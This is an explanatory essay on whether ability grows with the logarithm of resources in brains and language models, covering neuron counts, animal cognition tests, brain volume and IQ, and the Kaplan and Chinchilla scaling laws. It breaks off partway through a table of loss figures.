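# Logarithmic returns to scale in brains and language models, and whether models trained on human text can surpass the best human abstraction

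## What do the two claims say, and where do they come from?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that predicts text. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and using more text and computation. Forecasts of AI often combine two claims about where this leads. The first is that intelligence, in both brains and machines, grows only with the logarithm of the resources used, so each equal gain requires a multiple of the resources needed for the last one. The second is that a model trained on human text can at best reproduce human thought, and so cannot form better abstractions than the best researchers do. Anyone who accepts both claims will expect AI to slow down and then stall somewhere near human ability.

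### How a language model learns, and what that costs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes the probabilities in a very long calculation controlled by numbers called parameters. McBride (2026) writes in *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on what these models can do for business strategists, that they often have close to a trillion parameters.

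The parameters start out random, and the first stage of training, pretraining, gives them useful values. The training program has the model predict each next token in a passage of human writing, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that makes the true token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69; at 10% it is 2.30, and at 100% it is zero. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text. The average never reaches zero, because people's next words are partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor.

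Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers also use the term effective compute, which accounts for improvements in methods. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, each operation counts double. Inference compute is the number of operations the trained model uses to answer, and it rises when the model reasons at length or makes many attempts.

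### Three ways to grow

Suppose that one unit of resources buys one unit of ability. What do 10, 100 and 1,000 units buy?

| Resources | Linear | Power law (exponent 1/2) | Power law (exponent 1/20) | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.12 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1.26 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1.41 | 4 |

Under linear growth, ability grows in proportion to resources. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in resources multiplies ability by the same factor, which is about 3.2 in the third column and 1.12 in the fourth. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds the same amount. The table uses 1 for that amount, but the choice is arbitrary and could as well be a tenth of a point or fifty points, so it isn't meaningful that values in the last column can be higher than those in the fourth.

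The exponent of 1/20 comes from language models. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. In the data it discusses, accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of compute. Doubling accuracy therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

The steps in that column are 0.12, 0.14 and 0.15. They are growing, as they must under a power law, but so slowly that someone with only these four rows and some measurement noise could easily mistake the curve for a logarithm. The difference becomes clear only over a much longer range. People often use "logarithmic" loosely to describe both kinds of progress.

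### The log of the resources

The current wording of the first claim comes from *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Altman mainly had three things in mind: the text a model learns from, the compute spent on training it and the compute it uses to answer.

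Altman gave no formula and named no scale for intelligence. The missing scale matters more, because a curve can be logarithmic on one scale and straight on another. As support, Altman cited scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that have held over many orders of magnitude but mostly predict loss.

Altman meant the sentence optimistically, though it is easy to read as pessimistic. If every tenfold increase in resources raises ability by another step, then further steps are always possible, and the post describes the gains from spending as continuous and predictable. Altman added that each step is worth far more than the one before, which is a separate claim about economics. Logarithmic returns also need not mean slow progress. If resources grow tenfold every year, ability rises by the same amount every year.

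*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that effective compute has been growing at about that rate. The essay bases its case for logarithmic scaling mainly on the S-shaped curves that test scores follow. It estimates a gain of about 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, but allows for anything from 25 to 100. With a range that wide, the figure is a guess, and it also depends on the relationship being logarithmic.

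The comparison with brains is much older. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford, blamed AI's disappointing record on computers that were about a million times too weak. He began with the number of neurons that animals need. A hundred are enough for most animals that stay fixed in one place, a thousand for a slug or a worm, a million for the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, a billion for vision that forms images, and a hundred billion for anything near human intelligence.

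This ladder doesn't establish a logarithmic curve, or any other, because Moravec put no number on how much cleverer a bee is than a slug. It looks logarithmic because every rung is a multiplication, though the factors are unequal (10, 1,000, 1,000 and 100).

The factor of a million came from two estimates. The first was based on human vision. Moravec estimated that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-pixel image ten times a second, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, a standard machine in AI laboratories at the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. The second estimate compared the computer's information flow with that of 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, and gave roughly the same gap. Moravec summed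 up the argument with an analogy from aviation, "With enough power anything will fly," and expected falling prices to close the gap within about ten years.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put animals and machines on one chart with both axes marked in powers of ten. A slug is near a laboratory computer, a bee is near the fastest supercomputers of the day, and a sperm whale is above a human. The vertical axis shows only bits processed per second, and the whale's position makes it hard to treat that as a direct measure of intelligence.

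Moravec's essay drew a sceptical reply within weeks. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note filed under the initials of John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, doubts that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. It also suggests that existing computers might reach that level if programmed well enough, but grants that the shortest path may well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

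The modern claim partly accounts for this objection, because effective compute counts a better idea as extra computing power. But this makes the claim harder to test, because the value of an idea can't be counted directly, as operations can, and has to be estimated from the improvement it is supposed to explain.

Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, traces this line of thought from Moravec's essay to the present. Moravec's 1998 update moved his forecast for affordable human-level hardware to the 2020s, and Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods relying on more computation have kept beating methods that build in human knowledge. This tradition holds that computing power matters most, but not that returns to it are logarithmic. Taken literally, Moravec's 1998 remark that AI improves at the same pace as researchers' hardware sounds closer to proportional returns.

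### A machine that averages its authors

The second claim has a strong form and a weaker one. In the strong form, a model can only return the average of the people who wrote its training text. The fiction writer Ted Chiang brought the idea to a wide audience in August 2024 with *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* in The New Yorker. When a user asks for a ten-thousand-word story in a short prompt, the model has to make nearly all the choices. One way to do that, Chiang wrote, is to average the choices that other writers have made, which produces the least interesting choices possible.

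David Cropley, who studies innovation at the University of South Australia, expressed the idea mathematically. *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* (Dolan, 2025) reports that he scores creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. He treats a model's probable words, such as "mat" after "the cat sat on the", as effective and its improbable words as novel, so he sets novelty equal to one minus effectiveness. Creativity is then e(1 − e), where e is effectiveness, and it peaks at 0.25 when e is 0.5. Cropley matches that peak to the border between everyday amateur work and professional work, and concludes that a language model "will always produce something average".

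The ceiling follows entirely from setting novelty equal to one minus effectiveness. The same rule would prevent humans from scoring above 0.25. The rule also treats a whole work as if it were a single word, but the last line of a new proof may be nearly certain given the lines before it, even when the proof as a whole surprises its readers. Dolan notes that the linear rule is a simplification and that the analysis assumes simple ways of picking the next token.

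McBride is more careful and says that "mean" is a loose metaphor. A trained model holds a whole distribution of possible continuations, including rare ones. McBride locates the problem in the model's output, because frequent patterns get most of the probability and the usual methods of picking tokens seldom produce rare ones. In McBride's example, 90% of the statements in a body of text credit Hamlet to Shakespeare and 10% to Marlowe, and the model will almost always answer Shakespeare.

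That bias is real, but it favours the most common answer rather than an average, since answers such as "Shakespeare" and "Marlowe" can't be averaged. It also depends on the prompt. When a text opens like a specialist's paper, a specialist's next sentence becomes more likely, so a model lowers its loss by predicting what a specialist would write, even if specialists wrote little of the training text.

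The weaker form of the claim is harder to dismiss. It says that a model can match the best writers in its training data when the context calls for it, but cannot exceed them. A model's training loss falls as its predictions come closer to what people actually write, and writing something better does not lower it. Where people commonly make a mistake, the best prediction includes the mistake. McBride cites tests in which models repeated popular falsehoods, such as the claim that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand. On this view, a model's progress should slow as it nears the best human work, because it has nothing better to copy.

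The weaker form is an argument about pretraining. It applies less clearly to models later trained with rewards for correct answers, because their target is then no longer human text.

### What "abstraction" can mean

Abstraction is forming a general concept or rule from particular cases and using it correctly in new ones. People who say that models can or cannot do it often have different achievements in mind. The mathematical idea of a group helps distinguish these achievements. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo.

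A student applies a known concept to a new case when working out which group describes the symmetries of an unfamiliar crystal. Mathematicians combine known concepts in a new way when they join the concept of a group to that of a smooth surface to study operations that vary continuously. Nineteenth-century mathematicians formed a new concept when they first saw that certain facts about equations and certain facts about symmetry were instances of the same thing.

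McBride makes similar distinctions, partly using terms from the philosopher Margaret Boden. McBride considers reapplying an existing pattern routine for a language model, and cites experiments in which models often equalled or beat people at analogies. Models also do well at what Boden called combinatorial creativity, the mixing of familiar ideas, as in McBride's example, "an orange-slice sandwich". McBride expects models to fail at transformational creativity, which changes the framework itself, and describes scientific breakthroughs as currently out of reach. McBride finished the paper in January 2026, before most of that year's evidence on this question appeared.

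The second claim is most interesting when it concerns new concepts. A model could be enormously useful by applying known concepts faster and more reliably than any expert, yet form no concept that the experts lacked. But the line between combining old concepts and forming new ones is blurred. Groups of continuous operations, for example, began as a combination and soon became a concept with its own name and literature. If every new concept is dismissed as "only" a recombination of old ones, no counterexample can be found in machines or in humans.

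### Why either claim can hold without the other

The first claim concerns how quickly ability grows with resources, and the second concerns whether that growth stops at the human level. A logarithm has no upper limit, so if returns are logarithmic and there is no human ceiling, models would overtake the best researchers given enough resources. Returns could also be steep but limited by a ceiling, in which case models would quickly reach the level of the best authors in their training data and stay there. Evidence that progress requires increasing resources is therefore not evidence for a human ceiling, and a single new concept from a model would not be evidence of how many resources the next one would require.

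The LessWrong essay *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* accepts logarithmic returns and treats going beyond human data as a separate, additional difficulty. It argues that getting behaviour worth an IQ of 200 from text by people with IQs between 50 and 150 looks hard, and that developers would have to pay for better data. It predicts that this will slow progress past the human range but not stop it.

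In practice, the two claims are connected through training data. Data is one of Altman's three resources, and the supply of human text is limited. By the essay's estimate, increasing compute tenfold each year requires more than three times as much training data each year. If human text ran short, a model could stall near the human level even if there were no ceiling in principle, and the resulting graph would look much the same as one with a ceiling.

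## Does intelligence in animals and people grow with the logarithm of brain size?

Moravec's ranking from slug to human included rough neuron counts but no measure of intelligence. Biologists have since counted the neurons of more than 200 vertebrate species, and psychologists have compared brain scans with test scores in tens of thousands of people. In both sets of data, larger brains or more neurons tend to go with better performance, but the data are too weak to establish that the relationship follows a logarithm or any other particular curve.

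### Counting neurons

The traditional way to count neurons is stereology. A researcher slices the brain, counts the cells inside small, randomly chosen frames on some of the slices, and multiplies their density by the volume of the tissue. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced an alternative, the isotropic fractionator, which turns the tissue into a uniform liquid, so any small sample represents the whole.

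Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used this method on half a whale brain. They cut the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most higher thinking, into 148 blocks and ground each one in detergent, which broke up the cells but left their nuclei floating in the liquid. They added a dye that made the nuclei glow under a microscope and shook the liquid. Then they counted the nuclei in four tiny samples and scaled up to the full volume to estimate the number of cells. To estimate the number of neurons, they multiplied that total by the share of nuclei that took up a second stain, which sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons.

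### Neurons or brain size?

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argued that cognitive ability depends on the absolute number of neurons. Researchers had long preferred the encephalization quotient, the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the mass expected for its body size. People score 7 to 8, the highest of any mammal. But capuchin monkeys have much higher quotients than gorillas and do worse on cognitive tests. Brain mass alone predicts ability better among primates, but it fails when the comparison includes other animals. Capuchins behave in far richer ways than capybaras, even though their brains weigh 52 grams and capybaras' weigh 75.

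Neuron counts can explain this, because primates pack their neurons more tightly. In other mammals, neurons get much bigger as the brain does. In the formulas that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use, the number of cortical neurons in primates grows as brain mass to the power 0.93, so doubling the mass gives about 1.9 times as many neurons. In whales and their hoofed relatives, the exponent is 0.60, so doubling the mass gives only about 1.5 times as many.

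The counts below come from the same paper, except the pilot whale's, which is a stereological estimate from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014).

| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 billion |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 billion |
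| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 | 37.2 billion |

Humans come out well ahead of the elephant in the table only because it leaves out neurons outside the cortex. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the whole brain of one African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a large role in movement. The researchers suspect that the surplus serves the trunk or very low-pitched communication. Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that cognitive ability tracks the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. The elephant result did not fit that proposal, so it was narrowed to cortical neurons alone, which is a reasonable revision but one made after the result was known.

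Pilot whales are a bigger problem, because they may have about twice as many cortical neurons as people. Mortensen and colleagues examined ten and estimated between 29 and 46 billion in each. If that is right, the number of cortical neurons can't account for what is special about human thinking.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think that the stereological figures are far too high. An earlier stereological study had given the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times their own count. They attribute the difference to sparse sampling, because the earlier team counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in frames so small that many would have contained none. Mortensen's team counted about 198 neurons per pilot whale. The formula for whales and hoofed animals would give those whales about 3.5 billion cortical neurons, more than a monkey has but fewer than a great ape has.

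The lower figure is more plausible because it fits the pattern in related species, but it is a prediction rather than a count. The corresponding formula for primates predicts that people have 24.5 billion neurons, 50% more than they do. Thin sampling also doesn't fully explain the difference. It should make estimates scatter widely, but it is less clear why it would make them about ten times too high in all ten whales.

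### Giving the same test to a lemur and a crow

To plot intelligence against neuron count, researchers also need a test that very different animals can take. In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two such tests to 567 animals from 36 species.

In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under one container, then watches the experimenter move the food to another. It fails if it goes back to the first container. Across all the species, absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, and much better than brain size relative to body size.

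Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none were true crows. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) repeated the cylinder task with 25 birds in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*. Ravens succeeded on every trial, jackdaws on 97% and New Caledonian crows on 92%. In the original study, chimpanzees scored 100%, bonobos 95% and gorillas 94%. A gorilla's brain has more than 90 times the volume of a jackdaw's. Great tits, whose brains have about a thousandth of the volume of a chimpanzee's, scored 80% in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018).

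These results show that no single curve can give every animal's cylinder score from its brain volume. They don't show that ravens are as intelligent as chimpanzees, because two species that both score 100% may differ a great deal on harder tasks. Kabadayi and colleagues found that absolute brain volume still predicted scores among birds, and suggested that neuron counts might explain why crows match apes.

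The A-not-B results look different. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed MacLean's data and found that monkeys and apes were the only group to score above chance. Rodents, birds, and lemurs and their relatives did not. Some of these groups contained very few species, so the analysis could have missed a modest ability. MacLean's team also gave each animal only one A-not-B trial, compared with ten cylinder trials, which makes the A-not-B scores noisier.

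On the cylinder task, by contrast, Dunbar and Shultz found no significant difference between the major groups of animals. They also found that different tests of self-control mostly don't rank primate species in the same way. One research team had given five tasks to seven species, and the scores split into two clusters, which Dunbar and Shultz interpret as self-control and an understanding of physical cause and effect.

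In *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015), Michael Beran objected to calling this ability self-control and disputed that MacLean's results explain how self-control evolved. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a bigger one later, whereas these tasks only require an animal to hold back a movement. In *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025), Loyant, Collins and Joly reviewed 143 papers and concluded that the common tests often lack validity (they may not measure the intended ability) and reliability (they may not give consistent results).

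Even if every species took a perfectly reliable cylinder test, the scores could not show whether intelligence grows with the logarithm of brain size. That would require a scale with equal steps, and no such scale exists for comparing species. Cylinder test scores are percentages, and it isn't obvious that going from 50% to 60% takes as much extra intelligence as going from 90% to 100%. Kabadayi and colleagues did fit a model to their bird scores that uses the logarithm of brain volume, a common choice when sizes range widely. But they chose that form in advance and compared absolute with relative brain size, so the good fit is not evidence for a logarithm over other curves.

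### More neurons usually means a bigger body

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated how many neurons *Tyrannosaurus rex* had and inferred from that number that it shared important cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) reject the inference in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. They accept that neuron counts correlate with some cognitive abilities, but consider the correlation too noisy to predict how an animal behaves. They know of only one study that used measured neuron counts and corrected for how closely species are related. It found that the counts predict how often birds invent new ways of feeding, which supports Herculano-Houzel's view for one kind of behaviour in one class of animals.

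Their main evidence is that body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons across mammals, and about 90% across primates. People have roughly as many of these neurons as expected for a primate of their weight. Some of a big animal's extra neurons may therefore serve its larger body rather than add to its intelligence.

In earlier work, Caspar and colleagues cited the very high whale counts as evidence against Herculano-Houzel, but they withdrew that argument after the new count from the minke whale.

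### Brain volume and IQ in people

Some of these difficulties disappear within one species, because people can all take the same tests and scanners can measure the volume of a living brain. The first study to do this with magnetic resonance imaging found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ in healthy men, but later studies mostly found much weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. The paper then repeated the analysis under many rules for choosing and combining the studies. Most reasonable rules gave values in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. Selective reporting had probably inflated the estimate somewhat.

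*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) avoided mixing studies by using one large British health project, in which people aged 44 to 81 had the same kind of scan and took up to four cognitive tests. Brain volume correlated at 0.276 with general intelligence, the ability the tests have in common. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences it accounts for, so brain volume accounts for about 8% of the differences in IQ by this estimate and 6% by the earlier estimate.

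In the UK Biobank, the average brain volume is about 1,168 cubic centimetres and the standard deviation is 111, or 9.5% of the average, which rounds to 10%. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 by definition. With a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, a person whose brain is 10% larger than average will have an IQ 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points higher, on average.

If the relationship is linear, each additional 10% of the average volume is associated with another 3.6 points, so doubling the average volume is associated with 36 points. If it is logarithmic, each 10% increase over the current volume is associated with 3.6 points. Doubling the volume takes ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about 7.3, such increases, which gives about 26 points.

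| Brain volume compared with average | Straight line (IQ points) | Logarithm (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% smaller | −7.2 | −8.4 |
| 10% larger | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| 20% larger | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| Twice as large | +36 | +26 |

About 95% of people have brains within 20% of the average size. In that range, the two curves are never much more than one IQ point apart, while the scores of people with equally large brains have a standard deviation of more than 14 points. For practical purposes, both curves fit equally well. An enormous and very uniform sample might show a slight bend, but the bend could come from the test. Test makers set IQ scores by rank so that they follow a bell curve, and the step from 100 to 115 may not take as much extra ability as the step from 130 to 145.

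A doubled brain is ten standard deviations above the average, far outside the data. The 10% standard deviation also combines men and women. The spread within each sex is narrower, and using it would raise both figures, 36 and 26.

More importantly, both numbers come from correlations, so neither estimates how much a person's score would change if their brain doubled in size. Genes, nutrition and health in childhood could affect both brain size and test scores, in which case some of the 3.6 points would not be caused by brain volume. Cox and colleagues mention that men's brains are about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's on average. If each standard deviation added 3.6 points, men would score about 5 points higher on average, but studies find little or no difference in average intelligence.

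Animals allow more direct tests, and Caspar and colleagues describe the results as equivocal. Guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and do better on cognitive tests, but laboratory mice with more neurons don't do better. In people, indirect estimates of neuron number correlate moderately with intelligence, but the correlation differs markedly between the sexes. Cox and colleagues found no such difference in the correlation between total brain volume and intelligence.

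### Why do people differ so much?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has asked why some people can do things that most others could not do with any amount of effort, even though human brains are all similar in size. By the UK Biobank figures, a brain two standard deviations above the average size is only about 1.5 times as large as one two standard deviations below it. In artificial networks, error falls slowly with size, so a difference this small would barely affect performance.

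One answer is that people's brains differ mainly in how well they are built. Cox and colleagues combined several measures of the brain's tissue, including the condition of the white matter that connects its regions. Together these accounted for 13.6% of the differences in general intelligence among older participants and 5.4% among the middle-aged, which gives the answer some support but leaves most of the differences unexplained. Genetic evidence also fits this answer. In *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021), Deary, Cox and Hill report that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in test scores across all ages, and for 70% or slightly more in some adult samples. Most of this genetic effect can't come from making the brain larger, since size accounts for so little of the variation. But Deary and colleagues also say that nobody has a good account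 of the mechanisms.

Another answer is that, over decades of learning, a small head start in mathematics could grow into a very large difference in what two people know and can do. Deary and colleagues think that intelligence probably leads people to get more education, and that education has a smaller effect on intelligence.

People may also differ less than they seem to. IQ ranks people against each other, so it spreads them out however similar they are. Long tasks can also magnify small differences. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 37% of the time, while someone who gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it only 13% of the time and so look far less capable.

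All three answers may be partly right. The first two also explain why comparing people is a poor way to learn how additional neurons would affect intelligence. Brain size is one of the traits that vary least between people, and its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences.

### What limits the size of brains

If extra neurons help, the most obvious reason evolution didn't add more is the energy they use. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) start from earlier findings that a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons. They counted neurons in eight species of the order Carnivora and found that larger cortices usually have more neurons only up to the size of a dog. A golden retriever had more cortical neurons than a lion or a brown bear. The bear's cortex was about nine times as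 heavy as a cat's but had about the same number of neurons, 250 million.

The researchers argue that large hunters use a lot of energy pursuing an uncertain supply of food, and can't support many neurons on top of a big body. That is plausible, but they examined only one lion and one bear, and they inferred the shortage of energy from the neuron counts.

Space also limits how many neurons a brain can have. Neurons in an elephant's cortex are much larger than in a human's, so a milligram of its grey matter contains about 3,700 of them, compared with about 21,000 in a person. Primates avoid most of this loss of density, but a human baby's head still has to fit through the birth canal.

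Such constraints would stop brains from growing under almost any relationship between neuron count and ability. If each doubling of neurons added the same amount of ability but doubled the food an animal needed, further growth would soon not be worth the extra food. If ability grew in proportion to neurons, growth would still stop once an animal couldn't find more food. That human brains stopped at about 16 billion cortical neurons is therefore weak evidence about how much ability another 16 billion would have added. Computers need energy too, but foraging and birth don't limit their size.

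### The part that culture plays

A chimpanzee has nearly four times as many cortical neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has about two and a half times as many as a chimpanzee. If ability grew with the logarithm of that number, a chimpanzee would be closer in ability to a human than to a rhesus monkey. This seems absurd if we judge ability by achievements, since only humans have written books or gone to the Moon. By that standard, returns to brain size seem much better than logarithmic, at least near the top.

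But those achievements came from culture as well as from brains. People with brains about as large as ours lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed or wrote. With the same kind of brain, a student today learns in a few years what mathematicians took centuries to work out. Deary and colleagues write that IQ scores also rose from generation to generation through the middle half of the twentieth century, for reasons that remain unclear. The rise was much too fast for genetic change, so the cause must lie in how people lived and learned.

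Experience affects animals' test scores too. Kabadayi and colleagues cite an experiment in which New Caledonian crows did significantly better on the A-not-B task after being trained to follow human hands. In MacLean's study, four of the seven bird species improved over their ten attempts at the cylinder task, perhaps because they were learning what a transparent surface is.

Culture could therefore make the return to extra neurons look larger than it is, because people have both more neurons than chimpanzees and far more accumulated knowledge. But perhaps only a brain of about human size can sustain that accumulation. The extra neurons would then be partly responsible for what culture adds, and the return would jump at the size where culture becomes possible. A smooth curve fitted to the other animals would not show that jump.

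## How fast do language models improve with scale?

Language models are much easier to measure than brains because a developer can train one design in many sizes on the same kind of text and compare the models' losses on passages that none of them has seen. Loss falls smoothly as the models grow, roughly following a power law rather than a logarithm. Whether that is better or worse than logarithmic returns depends on which form of the loss one plots.

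### The first power laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Changing a network's proportions by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent if the number of parameters stayed the same.

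Three quantities did matter, and each had its own power law, in which the loss equals a constant divided by the quantity, all raised to a small exponent. The table gives the exponents and what follows from them, assuming the other two quantities aren't limiting the model.

| Resource | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% lower | about 9,000 times |
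| Training text | 0.095 | 20% lower | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 11% lower | about 1 million times |

A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, which is how most people have seen these results. Weng (2026) calls scaling laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Taken literally, the formulas let loss fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew the lines would have to flatten before that, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

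### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the missing floor. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on limited text. Their sum is the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

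The work also changed how developers divide compute between model size and training text. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original method in several ways and confirmed the advice.

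The constants held up less well. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 training runs from the coloured dots in a chart in the 2022 paper, set aside five outliers and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the 2022 team later confirmed. The team had also rounded β down from 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The corrected constants imply an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used. The original constants imply about 70, and this mismatch with Chinchilla was one warning sign.

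The table shows the results of applying both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the larger model takes about a hundred times as much compute to train.

| Part of the loss | Chinchilla, 2022 constants | Ten times larger, 2022 constants | Chinchilla, corrected constants | Ten times larger, corrected constants |
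|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| From limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| From limited text | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Reducible (sum of the two) | 0.247 | 0.124 | 0.157 | 0.069 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

With the 2022 constants, a hundred times the compute halves the reducible loss, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but lowers the total loss by only 6%. With the corrected constants, the reducible loss falls by 56% and the total by 4%. Both sets of constants give nearly the same total loss, which researchers can measure, but they split it differently into reducible and irreducible parts because nobody can measure the irreducible loss, E, directly.

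### Testing the scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought in January 2025, Toby Ord argued that these laws are evidence of poor scaling. His argument rests mainly on the figure of a million in the first table. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by 19%. Ord wrote that in most fields, people would take a need for such increases as proof that an approach wasn't working.

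The arithmetic is correct, and Kaplan and colleagues observed one such halving, with loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rose about a millionfold. But a second halving, to 1.5, is probably impossible however much compute is used, because the estimates of the irreducible loss are 1.7 and 1.8. The two teams used different text, so the comparison is rough. A measure that includes the irreducible loss will always make the last stretch of progress look hopeless.

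Halving the reducible loss alone still takes a large increase in compute, but far less than a factor of a million. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives that this loss falls as a power law in compute when a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and text. The exponent is αβ/(α + β), which is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones. Halving the loss therefore takes about 90 times the compute with the original constants, or about 50 times with the corrected ones.

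The total loss in the Chinchilla results bends away from a straight line when plotted against compute on a log-log chart. Ord also argued that this makes the results worse than a power law, but any power law with a floor added to it bends in the same way. There may also be some curvature that the floor doesn't explain. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to the 221 Chinchilla runs with at most 4 billion parameters and used them to predict the loss of larger runs. A power law was off by 1.34% on average and a gently curved alternative by 0.79%, so the power law is a good approximation but perhaps not the exact law.

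Is the relationship better or worse than logarithmic? The next table follows the worked example for one more step, using the corrected constants.

| Training compute | Total loss | 1 / total loss | 1 / reducible loss | Halvings of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.507 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.530 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.848 | 0.541 | 32.9 | 2.4 |

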